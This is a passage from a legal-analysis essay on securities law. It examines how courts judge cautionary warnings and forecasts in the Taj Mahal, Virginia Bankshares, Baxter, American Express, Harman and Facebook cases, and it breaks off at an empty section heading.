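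Becker's argument starts from the total mix test in *TSC*, under which a sentence that would matter in one document may not matter in another. He therefore read the statement about debt service together with the warnings. He concluded that any reasonable investor would have seen the bonds as a "rather risky, speculative investment" that might pay a high return or lose money, and would not have been swayed by one sentence about what the partnership believed. He thought reasonable people could not disagree about this, so he decided the question himself instead of leaving it to a jury.

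He wrote that a vague disclaimer that an investment has risks will ordinarily be inadequate, and that warnings must be "substantive and tailored to the specific future projections, estimates or opinions" that the plaintiffs challenge. The partnership's warnings were sufficient because they addressed its stated belief that it could repay the bonds.

Becker added that the partnership had not buried its warnings, and that the challenged statement itself "was buried amidst the cautionary language." He was right about the layout, which would normally help a company under the buried-facts doctrine because readers could hardly miss the bad news. It is less clear that burying good news makes it harmless. Someone thinking of lending money to a casino wants to know above all whether the borrower expects to repay it, and may well look for that statement. Becker's main argument also assumes that investors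 read the whole document, in which case they would have found the statement.

An investor can know that bonds are risky without knowing how risky they are. People who buy bonds at 14 percent already expect some chance of default. They have to decide whether the extra interest is worth that risk, and management's belief that the casino will earn enough to pay its debts could affect their decision even after many pages of warnings. Becker argues persuasively that the bondholders knew they might lose money, but he gives less reason to think they would have ignored what management believed about the odds.

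### When true statements neutralize a misleading one

Becker found support in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, which the Supreme Court had decided two years earlier. The case concerned First American Bankshares, formerly Financial General, whose takeover Judge Wald had examined. Through a subsidiary, First American owned 85 percent of a Virginia bank and wanted to force out the remaining shareholders through a merger at $42 a share. The bank's directors told those shareholders that the board had approved the merger because it offered them a "high" value. Doris Sandberg sued, and a jury found that her shares were worth $60 each.

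In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, the directors argued that they could not be liable for a misleading opinion if they had also disclosed the facts behind it, since shareholders could then judge for themselves. Justice David Souter (1991) partly agreed. He wrote that a misleading statement is immaterial if true statements discredit it so obviously that "the risk of real deception drops to nil." But he added that "not every mixture with the true will neutralize the deceptive." If only a financial analyst would notice the conflict, the statement remains materially misleading, because a proxy statement should inform readers and not "challenge the reader's critical wits."

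The directors' disclosures failed this test because they were half-truths. The directors reported that $42 was above recent market prices, but not that few shares changed hands in a market First American dominated. They compared the price with the bank's book value, the value of its assets in its accounts, without allowing for the rise in the value of its real estate. They never mentioned evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern. Even an analyst would have had trouble finding the problem in the proxy statement. Sandberg still lost. First American had enough votes to approve the merger without the minority shareholders, so the Court held that they could not show that the proxy statement had caused their loss.

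In their *Virginia Bankshares* brief, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had compared this problem to buried facts, because readers may not notice that a board's stated reason is false if they have to analyze the whole document to find out. The agencies also doubted that companies would often neutralize their own false statements, since a glaring contradiction would draw attention that a board trying to mislead people would want to avoid.

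Becker read Souter's opinion as implicitly approving the bespeaks-caution doctrine. He agreed that the defense fails if the subject, or the way a company presents it, would keep the warnings from offsetting the misleading effect for a reasonable investor. But Souter was describing true statements that are inconsistent with the misleading one, and the Taj Mahal warnings were consistent with the partnership's stated belief. A borrower can sincerely expect to repay a loan and still warn that it might not. An investor who understood every warning in the prospectus would have had no reason to suspect that the partnership didn't believe what it wrote on page 28.

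Becker could reply that this hardly matters because, given the warnings, nobody would have relied on the partnership's belief. That argument differs from Souter's and depends much more on a guess about how investors think.

### The $1.3 million a day

The bondholders also alleged that the partnership had failed to disclose that the Taj Mahal needed an average casino win of about $1.3 million a day to pay its debts. Becker assumed this was true but still held the omission immaterial as a matter of law. The partnership had disclosed the casino's size, the strength of the competition and the expected fall in win per square foot. He reasoned that a reasonable investor would understand from these facts that the casino needed "a particularly high daily casino win," so the number "would have been superfluous."

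This reasoning has some merit. The figure was an estimate that depended on other estimates, such as what the casino would cost to run. Investors already knew how much the partnership was borrowing and at what rate. After any failure, lawyers can think of one more number that would have made the danger clearer, and Gerry had warned that securities suits are "not a game of 'edit to win.'" Becker also rejected the complaint that the partnership should have compared its debt burden with those of other casinos. He thought such comparisons were the investor's job and feared that requiring them would produce the avalanche of trivial information that Marshall had described in *TSC*.

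But an investor could not have worked out the $1.3 million from the facts Becker listed. The interest is easy to calculate:

0.14 × $675 million = $94.5 million a year, or about $259,000 a day

That is only a fifth of the daily win the casino needed. To calculate the rest, an investor would have to estimate the casino's running costs and the hotel and restaurant earnings, which the partnership was much better placed to do. Knowing that the required win was "high" would not help anyone decide whether it was achievable.

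The bondholders also alleged that $1.3 million was about five times the average for Atlantic City's other casinos. Neither court tested this claim. If it was correct, and the Taj Mahal had roughly twice its rivals' floor space, it would have needed to win about two and a half times as much per square foot as they did. Yet the partnership itself was predicting that win per square foot would fall. An investor who saw these numbers together might have concluded that the casino was likely to fail, rather than merely risky.

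Becker's opinion is weakest here. Disclosing one number would not have overwhelmed investors, and it would have been more useful than much of what the partnership did print. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with Marshall's preference for resolving doubts in investors' favor, usually at trial. The figure might have been unreliable or already known to bond buyers, but that should have been decided at trial.

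The Taj Mahal opened in April 1990 and could not earn enough to cover its debts. It went through bankruptcy in 1991, and the bondholders accepted lower interest in exchange for half the ownership. They and Trump's other investors bore most of the losses, according to International Business Times (2016). The casino closed in October 2016, and a new owner reopened it as a Hard Rock hotel in 2018.

None of this proves that the partnership was lying in 1988. Gerry refused to infer fraud from the failure alone, rightly, because honest forecasts fail too. The bondholders also relied on a 1987 report by the accounting firm Laventhol and Horwath for the casino's previous owner. Its projections differed markedly from those in an appraisal cited in the prospectus, and proved more accurate. But Gerry saw no evidence that Trump's side knew about the report when it wrote the prospectus, and Becker did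 not consider the report because the bondholders had not properly raised it on appeal. The bondholders alleged that a leading casino analyst had warned Trump that the Taj Mahal probably could not pay its debts. International Business Times reports that the warning came before the casino opened, but it may still have come too late for the prospectus.

### A template for immunity?

Gerry himself noted the "troubling possibility" that managers would use the doctrine to "conceal deliberate misrepresentations beneath the mantle of broad cautionary language." Critics think the Taj Mahal case showed managers how to do this. Trump's lawyer Richard Posen argued in court that the warnings were "so complete, so repetitive, so obvious and so well designed" that nobody could have been misled, and later called the document a "perfect prospectus." Robert Schachter, one of the bondholders' lawyers, told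 International Business Times that the doctrine let "smart lawyers" get protection by filling documents with warnings.

In *The Bespeaks Caution Doctrine* (1997), the law firm Rogers & Wells recommended the doctrine as a useful way to get securities suits dismissed early. Congress had already passed a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995, and the Senate's report on the bill cited the Taj Mahal case.

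Early dismissal is especially damaging to investors with good claims. Jordan Thomas, a former SEC enforcement official, points out that plaintiffs usually need discovery, when they can demand a company's documents, to show that the company knew its forecast was false. If a judge dismisses the case because of the warnings, nobody finds out whether it knew. The Taj Mahal bondholders were a partial exception, because a tentative settlement in May 1991 let them examine evidence to check whether its terms were fair. In October they asked to cancel the settlement. Trump's side then asked Gerry to dismiss the case, and he declined to treat the material the bondholders submitted as part of their complaint.

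Defenders of the doctrine reply that companies need some way to make forecasts. Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the SEC, told International Business Times that plaintiffs' lawyers used to sue companies for any variation from their predictions. Posen asked how anyone could raise money for a project like the Taj Mahal if even a carefully qualified prospectus led to a lawsuit whenever the bonds lost value. Investors might suffer too, because managers who fear a trial over any failed forecast may stop publishing forecasts.

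The defenders can also point to the limits that both judges set. Becker required tailored warnings, and Katten's law-firm guide, *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, treats it as settled that warnings any issuer could use do not give adequate protection. Gerry excluded statements of present or past fact, so a company that misreports last year's sales cannot escape liability by warning that sales are uncertain. Judges have not always kept to Gerry's limit. Rogers & Wells reported that courts were extending the doctrine beyond forecasts to other alleged misrepresentations. Donald Langevoort had severely criticized the doctrine by then, but according to the legal guide *Judicial Interpretations*, he accepted that it may have a place if courts apply it carefully and case by case.

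Requiring tailored warnings prevents boilerplate better than it prevents dishonest forecasts. If the partnership had privately expected the casino to fail, it could still have printed the same warnings about the summer season and the twelve competitors. Those warnings would have been true and specific to the Taj Mahal, and Becker would have had the same reasons to dismiss the case. Gerry even argued that a forecast with adequate warnings cannot have been reckless. But a person can make a forecast without caring whether it is true and still accurately list the ways it might go wrong.

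In *Rethinking Cautions Accompanying Investment Predictions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the law professor Franklin Gevurtz separates "contingency cautions," which list events that could make a forecast wrong, from "credibility cautions," which give investors reasons to doubt the forecaster. A company gives a credibility caution if it admits that it did not investigate, or discloses facts so out of line with its forecast that readers may wonder whether it believes the forecast. Gevurtz argues that investors listen to managers' forecasts because they trust the managers' expertise, so only a credibility caution would lead them to disregard a bad one. He found that companies nearly always give contingency cautions, which tell investors little they didn't know and distract them from whether the managers are sincere.

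Gevurtz would excuse a forecast only if the company had given credibility cautions. He finds authority for this in *Omnicare* (2015), where the Supreme Court said that an opinion can mislead if the speaker hides how little investigation it rests on or omits facts that seriously undercut it. Gerry would probably have objected, since he wrote that managers need not issue a prospectus that "disparages the very viability of that investment." But under Gevurtz's rule, managers could disclose the awkward facts and let investors draw the conclusion, without running down their own project. If the bondholders' allegations were right, the $1.3 million a day was such a fact, and investors would have learned more about the partnership's forecast from it than from another page about competition.

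Becker also had no evidence about how real readers respond to warnings, and he may have expected too much of them. In *Disclaiming the Future* (2018), an experiment published in *The Accounting Review*, nonprofessional investors understood from a disclaimer that a company's forward-looking statements might be unreliable, but there was little sign that the disclaimer changed how much those statements influenced their valuations. The Taj Mahal warnings were longer and more specific than a typical disclaimer, and professional bond buyers may behave differently. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether readers who understand a warning will discount the forecast, as Becker's argument requires.

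A second experiment looked at investors who had already lost money. According to CFO magazine, disclaimers made them feel less wronged and less entitled to compensation, even when the company had used its forecasts to mislead them. If this also happens outside the laboratory, warnings prevent some lawsuits before a judge has to decide whether the warnings were adequate.

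## Baxter and American Express: what makes a warning meaningful

Two years after Becker ruled on the Taj Mahal bonds, Congress wrote a similar defense into law. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) contains a safe harbor that shields a company's forecasts from private lawsuits under certain conditions. Supporters argued that fear of litigation kept executives from sharing their forecasts with investors. In *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (2010), Allan Horwich traces the statute's phrase "meaningful cautionary statements" to Becker's opinion. Congress did not define "meaningful," and judges have disagreed about what it requires ever since.

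### What the statute protects

The safe harbor covers forward-looking statements, which include projections of revenue or earnings, management's plans and the assumptions behind them. A company can defend such a statement in three ways under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*. The warning defense applies if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful warnings about "important factors" that could make the results differ materially. The company can also show that the statement was immaterial, as a vague boast would be. The knowledge defense protects the company unless the investors prove that the executive who made or approved the statement had "actual knowledge" that it was false or misleading.

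The knowledge defense protects an executive who recklessly predicts next quarter's sales, even though recklessly misstating last quarter's sales can lead to liability under Rule 10b-5.

Congress excluded some of the riskier settings from the safe harbor, including initial public offerings, tender offers, penny stocks and forecasts inside formal financial statements. Companies that have recently broken certain securities laws cannot use it. It also excludes statements about a partnership's operations. A partnership was building the Taj Mahal, so its prospectus would probably not qualify for the safe harbor that Becker's opinion inspired. The judge-made doctrine still applies to many of the excluded statements. The safe harbor protects only against private lawsuits, so the SEC can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges.

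The conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote in its report that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice" for the warning defense. It wanted companies to give substantive information about things that could realistically upset the forecast. But they would not have to list everything, and they would not lose protection for omitting the factor that eventually caused the trouble. The committee also told judges not to examine the speaker's state of mind when they apply this defense, so a judge has to decide whether a company named the realistic risks without asking which risks its executives knew about.

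### Baxter's list of risks

In November 2001, Baxter International, a maker of medical products, forecast that in 2002 its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens," its earnings per share would grow by a percentage in the "mid teens," and its operating cash flow would be at least $500 million. It repeated these forecasts, which it often called "commitments," until July 18, 2002, when it reported disappointing second-quarter results. Its share price soon fell from $43 to $32, and investors sued.

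The investors alleged that Baxter knew its forecasts were too optimistic. They said its kidney-care division had missed its internal budgets for years, and that Baxter had closed plants in Sweden and Florida that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products. They also said a sterility failure in March 2002 had forced it to destroy several lots of a major product, at a loss of more than $10 million. Their other complaints were economic trouble in Latin America, a glut of one blood product and weak sales of another.

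Baxter had warned that results might differ because of more than a dozen factors. Most, such as interest rates, competing products and manufacturing capacity, could apply to any large manufacturer. Others were more specific to Baxter, including legal or regulatory developments involving three named series of dialyzers, the filters used to clean patients' blood. The trial judge thought this was specific enough and dismissed the case.

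In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), Judge Frank Easterbrook reversed that decision. He began by complaining that the requirement of meaningful warnings "is not itself meaningful." A company needs the safe harbor only if its disclosures were false or misleadingly incomplete. But in every such case, investors can argue that the warnings were inadequate too, because a full account of the risks would have kept the forecast from misleading anyone. If judges always accepted that argument, the safe harbor would never protect any company.

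Both sides agreed that boilerplate is not enough and that companies need not foresee what actually goes wrong. Easterbrook pointed out that these principles do not decide any real case. He rejected the investors' claim that Baxter's warnings were boilerplate, because some were plainly about Baxter. He also rejected Baxter's claim that mentioning its own businesses was enough. If it were, any company could list its product lines, add that "we could have problems in any of these," and escape liability even when it could see disaster coming.

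Easterbrook considered what a better warning might contain. Baxter could have disclosed the assumptions behind its forecasts and the range of growth it thought likely, perhaps 8 to 18 percent, with the odds of landing near either end. He thought investors would value this information but that the statute did not require it. Competitors could exploit some of the details, and some risks, such as a pending vote in Congress, are hard to express as probabilities. If companies had to write an elaborate document for every forecast, they might stop making forecasts. He therefore required them only to identify the principal risks they faced at the time.

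Baxter might have failed to name its main risks. For all the court could tell, those risks were the problems the investors described, and Baxter had mentioned none of them. It had also left its forecasts and warnings unchanged after the plants closed and after the sterility failure. Easterbrook could not determine the main risks from the warnings alone, so he allowed the case to proceed to discovery. Baxter could still win if its internal records showed that the risks it had named were the main ones.

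The statute does not require companies to update their forecasts, so Baxter might have been safer making its forecast once and then keeping quiet. By repeating the forecast after the facts had changed, it gave investors a new statement to challenge. Judge Wisdom had seen a similar problem in Pearl Brewing's shareholder letters.

The investors' case was not especially strong, but Easterbrook left its weaknesses for later. Baxter had announced the plant closings in a press release, and anyone could read about Latin America's economy. The sterility failure led to a loss of a little over $10 million, about 2 percent of the cash flow Baxter expected that year, though it may also have reduced future sales. Baxter also insisted that its full-year results came close enough to its forecasts.

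Critics thought Easterbrook had defeated the purpose of the statute by allowing discovery. Horwich wrote in 2004 that companies could use the safe harbor only after plaintiffs had had "a full opportunity to rummage through defendants' documents." The critics had support from the conference committee, which had written that the word "important" was not meant to give plaintiffs a chance to investigate which factors the company knew about. But the committee did not answer Easterbrook's practical point that a judge can recognize pure boilerplate by reading it but can't tell from a list of real risks whether the biggest one is missing.

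The Supreme Court declined to hear Baxter's appeal in March 2005, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005). The damage to companies was limited. In a BNA-published survey of rulings from late 2004 to late 2006, the lawyer Richard Rosen found that many courts still dismissed complaints before discovery because of the companies' warnings.

### A reader made of prices

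Baxter's press releases referred to the warnings in its SEC filings but did not repeat them. Its executives had discussed the forecasts aloud without telling listeners where to find the warnings, even though the statute requires speakers to do so. The investors also argued that warnings published elsewhere did not "accompany" these statements.

Easterbrook disagreed because the investors were suing under a theory known as fraud on the market. They claimed that professional traders had read or heard Baxter's forecasts and bid up the share price, which misled everyone who bought at that price. None of the investors claimed to have read or heard the forecasts themselves. Under their theory, the price of a widely followed stock reflects all public information. The price must therefore reflect the warnings as well as the forecasts, so the court treated the warnings as if Baxter had attached them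 to every statement.

That is consistent, since investors should not get the benefit of an efficient market for the forecasts alone. But it leaves very little room for the buried-facts doctrine. Chancellor Bouchard would not send shareholders on a "scavenger hunt" through a company's own filings, while Easterbrook assumed that professionals had already found the facts and adjusted the price. His assumption is more plausible for a large company such as Baxter than for a small one that few analysts follow. It also doesn't help a shareholder who has to vote on a merger, because she can't learn from the share price which conflicts of interest the directors had.

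### Why a universal warning tells readers nothing

Baxter's warnings were specific to its kind of business, but investors may still have learned almost nothing from them about the company's prospects. A warning is evidence that a company is in trouble only if troubled companies are more likely to print it than sound ones are.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 companies are hiding a serious problem, and that investors know this but can't tell which five. If all 100 companies print the same warning, 5 percent of the companies with a warning have a hidden problem, so an investor who reads one company's warning should still put the risk at 5 percent.

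Now suppose that 90 percent of the troubled companies print the warning but only 3 percent of the sound ones do:

Troubled companies with the warning: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

Sound companies with the warning: 0.03 × 95 = 2.85

Chance that a company with the warning is in trouble: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 2.85) = about 61 percent

The same words now raise the investor's estimate of the chance that the company is in trouble from 5 percent to about 61 percent. If a company did not print the warning, the estimate would fall to about half a percent.

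This situation would be hard to maintain. Warnings cost almost nothing to print and may help defeat a lawsuit, so lawyers for the sound companies will recommend them too. If 80 percent of the sound companies follow this advice, the chance that a company with the warning is in trouble drops below 6 percent, even if every company is honest.

The calculation assumes that investors already know how common the problem is, and a beginner may not. Someone who has never thought about exchange rates could learn from Baxter's filing that a stronger dollar hurts companies with foreign sales. But this general fact about international business does not help her judge whether Baxter will meet its forecast.

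Courts usually ask whether a warning is specific to the company, as Becker did when he required tailored warnings. That test excludes the emptiest warnings, but a company can write a specific one and reprint it every year, whatever happens. A more useful test would be whether the company would have written something different if its situation had been better. Baxter apparently would not have, since it kept the same text as its situation got worse.

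### American Express and the high-yield portfolio

Investors also sued American Express, whose financial-advice subsidiary had put 10 to 12 percent of its portfolio into high-yield debt while its peers stayed below 7 percent. This debt included junk bonds and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by a pool of other debts. American Express lost $123 million on these investments in 2000 and another $182 million in the first quarter of 2001. On April 2, 2001, it said it expected total losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower than in the first quarter."

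In early May, Kenneth Chenault, the chief executive, learned that more losses were coming. So many of the underlying bonds were defaulting that even the CDOs with good credit ratings might deteriorate. He asked how much money was at stake, and the head of the subsidiary replied, "We really don't know enough to even give you a range." American Express assigned two executives to find out. On May 15, before they had finished, the company filed a quarterly report that repeated the April forecast word for word.

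Several pages later, it warned that results could differ because of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector, which could result in further losses." In July the two executives estimated losses of about $400 million on the highly rated CDOs, and Chenault was "stunned." The company announced a total loss of $826 million, which included the cost of selling some of its riskier holdings.

In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), which FindLaw reprints, a federal appeals court ruled on the investors' claim about the May forecast. American Express argued that it had warned of the risk that came true. The court disagreed because the company had mentioned only the high-yield sector in general, while the danger came from defaults on the bonds behind its own CDOs. Even if the warning did refer to the company's portfolio, the court thought it "verges on the mere boilerplate." It amounted to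 saying that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated.

The judges also noticed that American Express had been using this language since at least January. It had printed the same warning before it reported the $182 million loss, and again after Chenault heard that more losses were coming. Because the wording was months old, the company could hardly have tailored it to its May forecast. American Express was certain to print the warning whether or not it had received bad news, so an investor who compared the warnings in the two reports could not have told that anything had changed.

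Some risks stay the same for years, so unchanged wording is not always a bad sign. A company that rewrote its warnings every quarter just to look attentive would make real changes harder for readers to spot. The unchanged wording counted against American Express because its executives had learned something important since they first used it.

In a brief filed at the court's request, the SEC said that American Express had warned of a possible deterioration that was already under way. The court accepted that a warning cannot be meaningful if it misleads readers about what has already happened, but found that the further losses were still in the future when the company filed its report.

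### Why American Express won anyway

The company lost on the warning defense but still had the knowledge defense. The investors had to describe facts that made it at least as likely as not that its executives knew the May forecast was false or misleading. They could do this by showing that the executives did not believe the forecast, knew they had no reasonable basis for it, or knew of undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it.

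The investors had a good argument that the executives had no basis for telling the public that the losses would be well below $182 million, because they could not estimate the losses even roughly. The court found this inference plausible and called the question close, but it found an innocent explanation more convincing. Chenault may have known that the portfolio was getting worse and still believed that the losses would be much smaller than before, which would explain why he was stunned in July. The company had started an investigation at once and published the results within about two months. The investors, whose whole case came from a single newspaper article, had suggested no reason why the executives would tell a lie that was bound to come out so soon.

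The court was probably right that nobody at American Express was planning a fraud. It was less convincing about the forecast's lack of a basis, because an executive can sincerely hope that losses will be small while knowing that nobody has counted them. Under the court's reasoning, the company was better off publishing its forecast before the investigation ended, since the same forecast would have been very hard to defend if the two executives had finished their work on May 14. But the ruling does not reward a company for refusing to investigate, because the judges gave American Express credit for investigating promptly.

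The vague warning did not hurt the company in the end. The statute protects a forecast that comes with a good warning, but it also protects one with a useless warning if the executives did not know the forecast was wrong. Companies therefore have a weaker reason to write good warnings than the phrase "boilerplate warnings will not suffice" suggests.

### Can a good warning protect a lie?

The judges in *Slayton* were more troubled by whether a company can use the warning defense if it left out a major risk it knew about. They called this a "thorny issue" but did not have to decide it.

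Suppose the second pump maker, which forecast that its sales would double, has just learned that its largest customer is leaving. Its executives publish the forecast anyway, with detailed warnings about the price of steel, a rival's new pump and delays at a factory under construction. These are all real and important risks to the company, but the forecast will fail because of the lost customer.

Horwich argues that the statute protects the pump maker from its investors. Congress put the word "or" between the defenses, so a company needs to satisfy only one. If its warnings identify some important factors, what its executives knew does not matter. The conference committee confirmed this when it wrote that the warning defense "does not depend on the state of mind of the defendant." Becker had reached the same result for the Taj Mahal bonds, even though the bondholders alleged that the partnership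 did not believe its own forecast.

Members of Congress knew that people read the bill this way. Opponents called it a license to lie, and President Bill Clinton vetoed it, partly because he thought the committee's report weakened the bill's requirement of meaningful warnings. Congress overrode the veto by 319 to 100 in the House and 68 to 30 in the Senate. Some supporters, including Senator Alfonse D'Amato, denied that the bill protected liars. Horwich gives these speeches little weight compared with the text and the committee's report. He also observes that the law professor John Coffee urged Clinton to veto the bill because it would protect knowing falsehoods, but argued after it passed that courts should read it as not protecting them.

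Matthew Brinker takes the opposite view in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012). He complains that under the majority's reading, "if there is caution, there is never fraud." He would let investors use evidence of what a company knew to show that its warnings were not meaningful. Under his proposed rule, a company would have to give substantive, tailored warnings and reasonably reveal anything it knew that made the forecast false or misleading. The pump maker would lose under this rule because it said nothing about its customer.

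A federal trial court in California had reasoned similarly in *SeeBeyond* (2003). It held that when a speaker knows a forecast is false, a warning can be meaningful only if it admits that the forecast is false or explains why it is. Horwich objects that this rule makes the warning defense and the knowledge defense almost identical, and courts try not to read a statute so that part of it is redundant.

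This objection is stronger than it first appears, and more awkward for his side. If investors cannot show that the executives knew a forecast was false, the company wins under the knowledge defense and its warnings are irrelevant. The warning defense can change the outcome only when investors have good evidence that the executives knew. So if the two defenses are separate, the warning defense mainly adds protection for people who probably lied. It can also save a judge from having to weigh the evidence about knowledge, which matters to companies that want a case over quickly. But a judge who uses it that way will sometimes dismiss the strongest claims along with the weak ones.

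Several courts have accepted this result without enthusiasm. Horwich reports that one appeals court called it "surprising," while a trial judge in Illinois asked whether Congress had meant to "immunize deliberate liars" and felt bound by the text to answer yes. Two other appeals courts suggested in passing that a knowing falsehood is never protected, but did not explain how to reconcile that with the word "or" in the statute.

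Horwich is right that one defense is enough under that word, but the word doesn't establish what a company must do to satisfy the warning defense. The statute requires warnings about "important factors," and for the pump maker no factor was more important than the loss of its largest customer. A judge could reject the warnings for that reason alone. Easterbrook did something close to this in Baxter's case, where he asked which risks the company "objectively faced."

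The court in *Slayton* doubted that judges could determine which risks a company faced without asking which ones it was aware of. That seems too pessimistic. Investors could prove that the customer had canceled its contract by producing the cancellation letter, without showing which executives had read it. They would still need discovery to get the letter, and the conference committee wanted to spare companies that expense. The disagreement over lies is therefore partly about how much evidence investors should see before a judge rules.

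An objective test would catch the pump maker, but it would miss a forecaster who hides an opinion instead of a fact. If the Taj Mahal partnership had named every principal risk and privately expected the casino to fail, it would have passed Easterbrook's test. Brinker's rule might reach that case, if a private expectation of failure counts as knowledge that the forecast is false. But the rule would also give plaintiffs a reason to search every company's email for a pessimist. During the debates, a senator raised a similar concern that a company might lose protection because someone in it had disagreed with the forecast.

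Even on Horwich's reading, the safe harbor does not cover lies about the present. If the pump maker's executives had supported their forecast by writing that their largest customer remained committed, investors could sue over that statement, however good the warnings were.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on present and past facts in a 2015 case against Harman International, a maker of audio equipment. Investors accused Harman of misleading them in the months before a planned merger fell through. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Revives Harman Investors' Securities Action* (2015), the court revived claims about two conference calls in which Harman discussed its personal navigation devices. It held that Harman's warnings had to be specific to the company and tailored to those statements. As The D&O Diary's *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in the PSLRA Safe Harbor*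 (2015) explains, the court also held that warnings cannot be meaningful if they fail to account for historical facts. Judges who follow this approach can reject many dishonest warnings by comparing them with what had already happened, without deciding whether anyone lied.

Harman asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may consider a company's knowledge when they assess its warnings. On February 29, 2016, the Court declined to hear the case. According to Orrick's *Storm Warning for Safe Harbor*, the refusal left the appeals courts divided, so investors with the same evidence of a lie could win in one part of the country and lose in another.

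## Facebook: warning that something might happen after it has happened

In the Taj Mahal, Baxter and American Express cases, companies used warnings as a defense, and the most they could lose if a warning was inadequate was that defense. Investors can also sue over the warning itself. Suppose the pump maker's largest customer has already canceled its contract, and the company writes in its next annual report that it "could lose a major customer." The sentence is literally true, since the company could lose another one. But most readers will assume that no major customer has left, because people don't usually describe something as a possibility when they know it has happened.

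Companies cannot avoid this problem by leaving warnings out, because the SEC requires the annual report (Form 10-K) to include a "Risk Factors" section describing the main risks of investing in the company's shares. Lawyers call a warning like the pump maker's a hypothetical risk factor, and the best-known case about one concerns Facebook.

### What Facebook knew and what it wrote

This account follows the shareholders' allegations. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, offered a personality quiz on Facebook. About 250,000 people took it, which also gave Kogan access to their Facebook friends' data. He collected data on more than thirty million users, most of whom had not consented. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, used the data to score American voters on five personality traits and reportedly used the scores for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign.

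*In re Facebook* (2023), a decision by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, sets out what the company knew. In September 2015 Facebook employees noticed that Cambridge Analytica was receiving huge amounts of user data, and some called the firm "sketchy." In November Facebook paid Kogan to tell its staff what he had learned from the data. The Guardian broke the story in December. Facebook said publicly that it was "carefully investigating," while one of its executives privately told Cambridge Analytica that it had violated Facebook's policies. Cambridge Analytica agreed to delete the personality scores. In June 2016 Kogan revealed that he had given Cambridge Analytica's chief executive raw user data as well, and the chief executive refused to certify that all of it was gone.

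Facebook filed its annual report on February 3, 2017. Under a heading about harm to its reputation and business, it warned that failing to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data." It added that if outside developers had inadequate security practices, users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed." It did not mention Cambridge Analytica. When newspapers published a much fuller account in March 2018, Facebook lost more than $100 billion, nearly 18 percent of its market value, in a week.

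### Which event was hypothetical?

The trial judge dismissed the claim about the risk factors, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the scandal was already hurting Facebook in February 2017. Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for two of the three appeals judges, reversed that ruling. She agreed that Facebook had no general duty to disclose the breach, but wrote that it had described the danger as "purely hypothetical when that exact risk had already transpired," and that a reasonable investor would have believed it. The warning could still mislead investors even though nobody yet knew how much damage would follow.

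McKeown relied on a 2021 decision by the same court about Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet had discovered a bug that had exposed users' data for three years. In its next two quarterly reports, it repeated an old warning that privacy concerns "could" harm its business and added that its risk factors had not materially changed.

Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He argued that Facebook had warned about harm to its reputation and business, not about whether breaches had occurred, and that the shareholders had not alleged that Facebook knew of any such harm when it filed the report. He wrote that an investor who read the warning as a promise that there had been no serious breach "wasn't acting so reasonably." He distinguished the Alphabet case because staff there had written a memo predicting that the bug would bring regulatory scrutiny, while nobody alleged that Facebook had made a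 similar prediction.

In its main warning, Facebook said that improper access could lead to misuse of data, which could harm the business. The disagreement depends on which "could" one focuses on. Bumatay is right that harm to the business was still uncertain, but the data had already been misused. His reading fits the warning about developers even less well, because that warning did not mention harm to the business. He had to take that from the heading and the next sentence.

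Bumatay also pointed out that Facebook had admitted in the same section that viruses, phishing and hacking "have occurred on our systems in the past." He thought this would keep any sensible reader from assuming that Facebook's data was secure. But the admission may have reassured a careful reader, who would notice that Facebook said hacking had occurred but used only "could" and "may" for misuse by developers. That reader would naturally conclude that developers had not yet misused the data.

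The majority also denied Facebook the safe harbor for forecasts, because Facebook had warned that it could not provide "absolute security" but had not acknowledged what it allegedly knew. At the oral argument, one judge had called the disclosures "so general" that they were not very helpful, according to *9th Circ. Judges Doubt Meta's 'Boilerplate' Risk Disclosures* (Atkins, 2023). But the judges rejected claims about two other warnings, including one that the public might stop seeing Facebook's products as trustworthy, because the shareholders had not alleged that those risks had materialized.

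### The Supreme Court declines to decide

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard argument on November 6, 2024. On November 22, the Court dismissed the case in a one-line order stating that it should not have agreed to hear the appeal. As Richard Coyne explains in the Georgetown Law Journal, the dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place and gave lower courts no guidance on risk factors.

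The case then returned to the trial judge, Edward Davila, who had already dismissed it three times. He allowed the risk-factor claim to proceed in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), but only for the original misuse of the data. The shareholders had forfeited the argument that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was still using the data. They had taken nearly eight years to get past the pleadings, and Davila did not decide whether their allegations were true.

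Two of Facebook's arguments involved buried facts. The first was that the market had known about the misuse since 2015, and Facebook produced newspaper articles to prove this. Davila found that most of them were about something else, such as Facebook's removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph, and mentioned Cambridge Analytica only in passing. One didn't refer to the Guardian's report until the second-to-last paragraph. He held that a company using this defense must show that the truth reached investors with enough intensity and credibility to counteract the company's own misleading statements. In Baxter's case, Easterbrook had been more willing to assume that the share price already reflects whatever is public.

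Facebook also argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers." Davila replied that the whole purpose of these filings is to inform the market, so false statements in them misinform it. Facebook's argument has some force about motive, since a company that wanted to spread a lie would probably choose a more widely read document. But if courts accepted it, companies could use the length of a filing as a defense for misleading statements in it.

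### Three answers in the appeals courts

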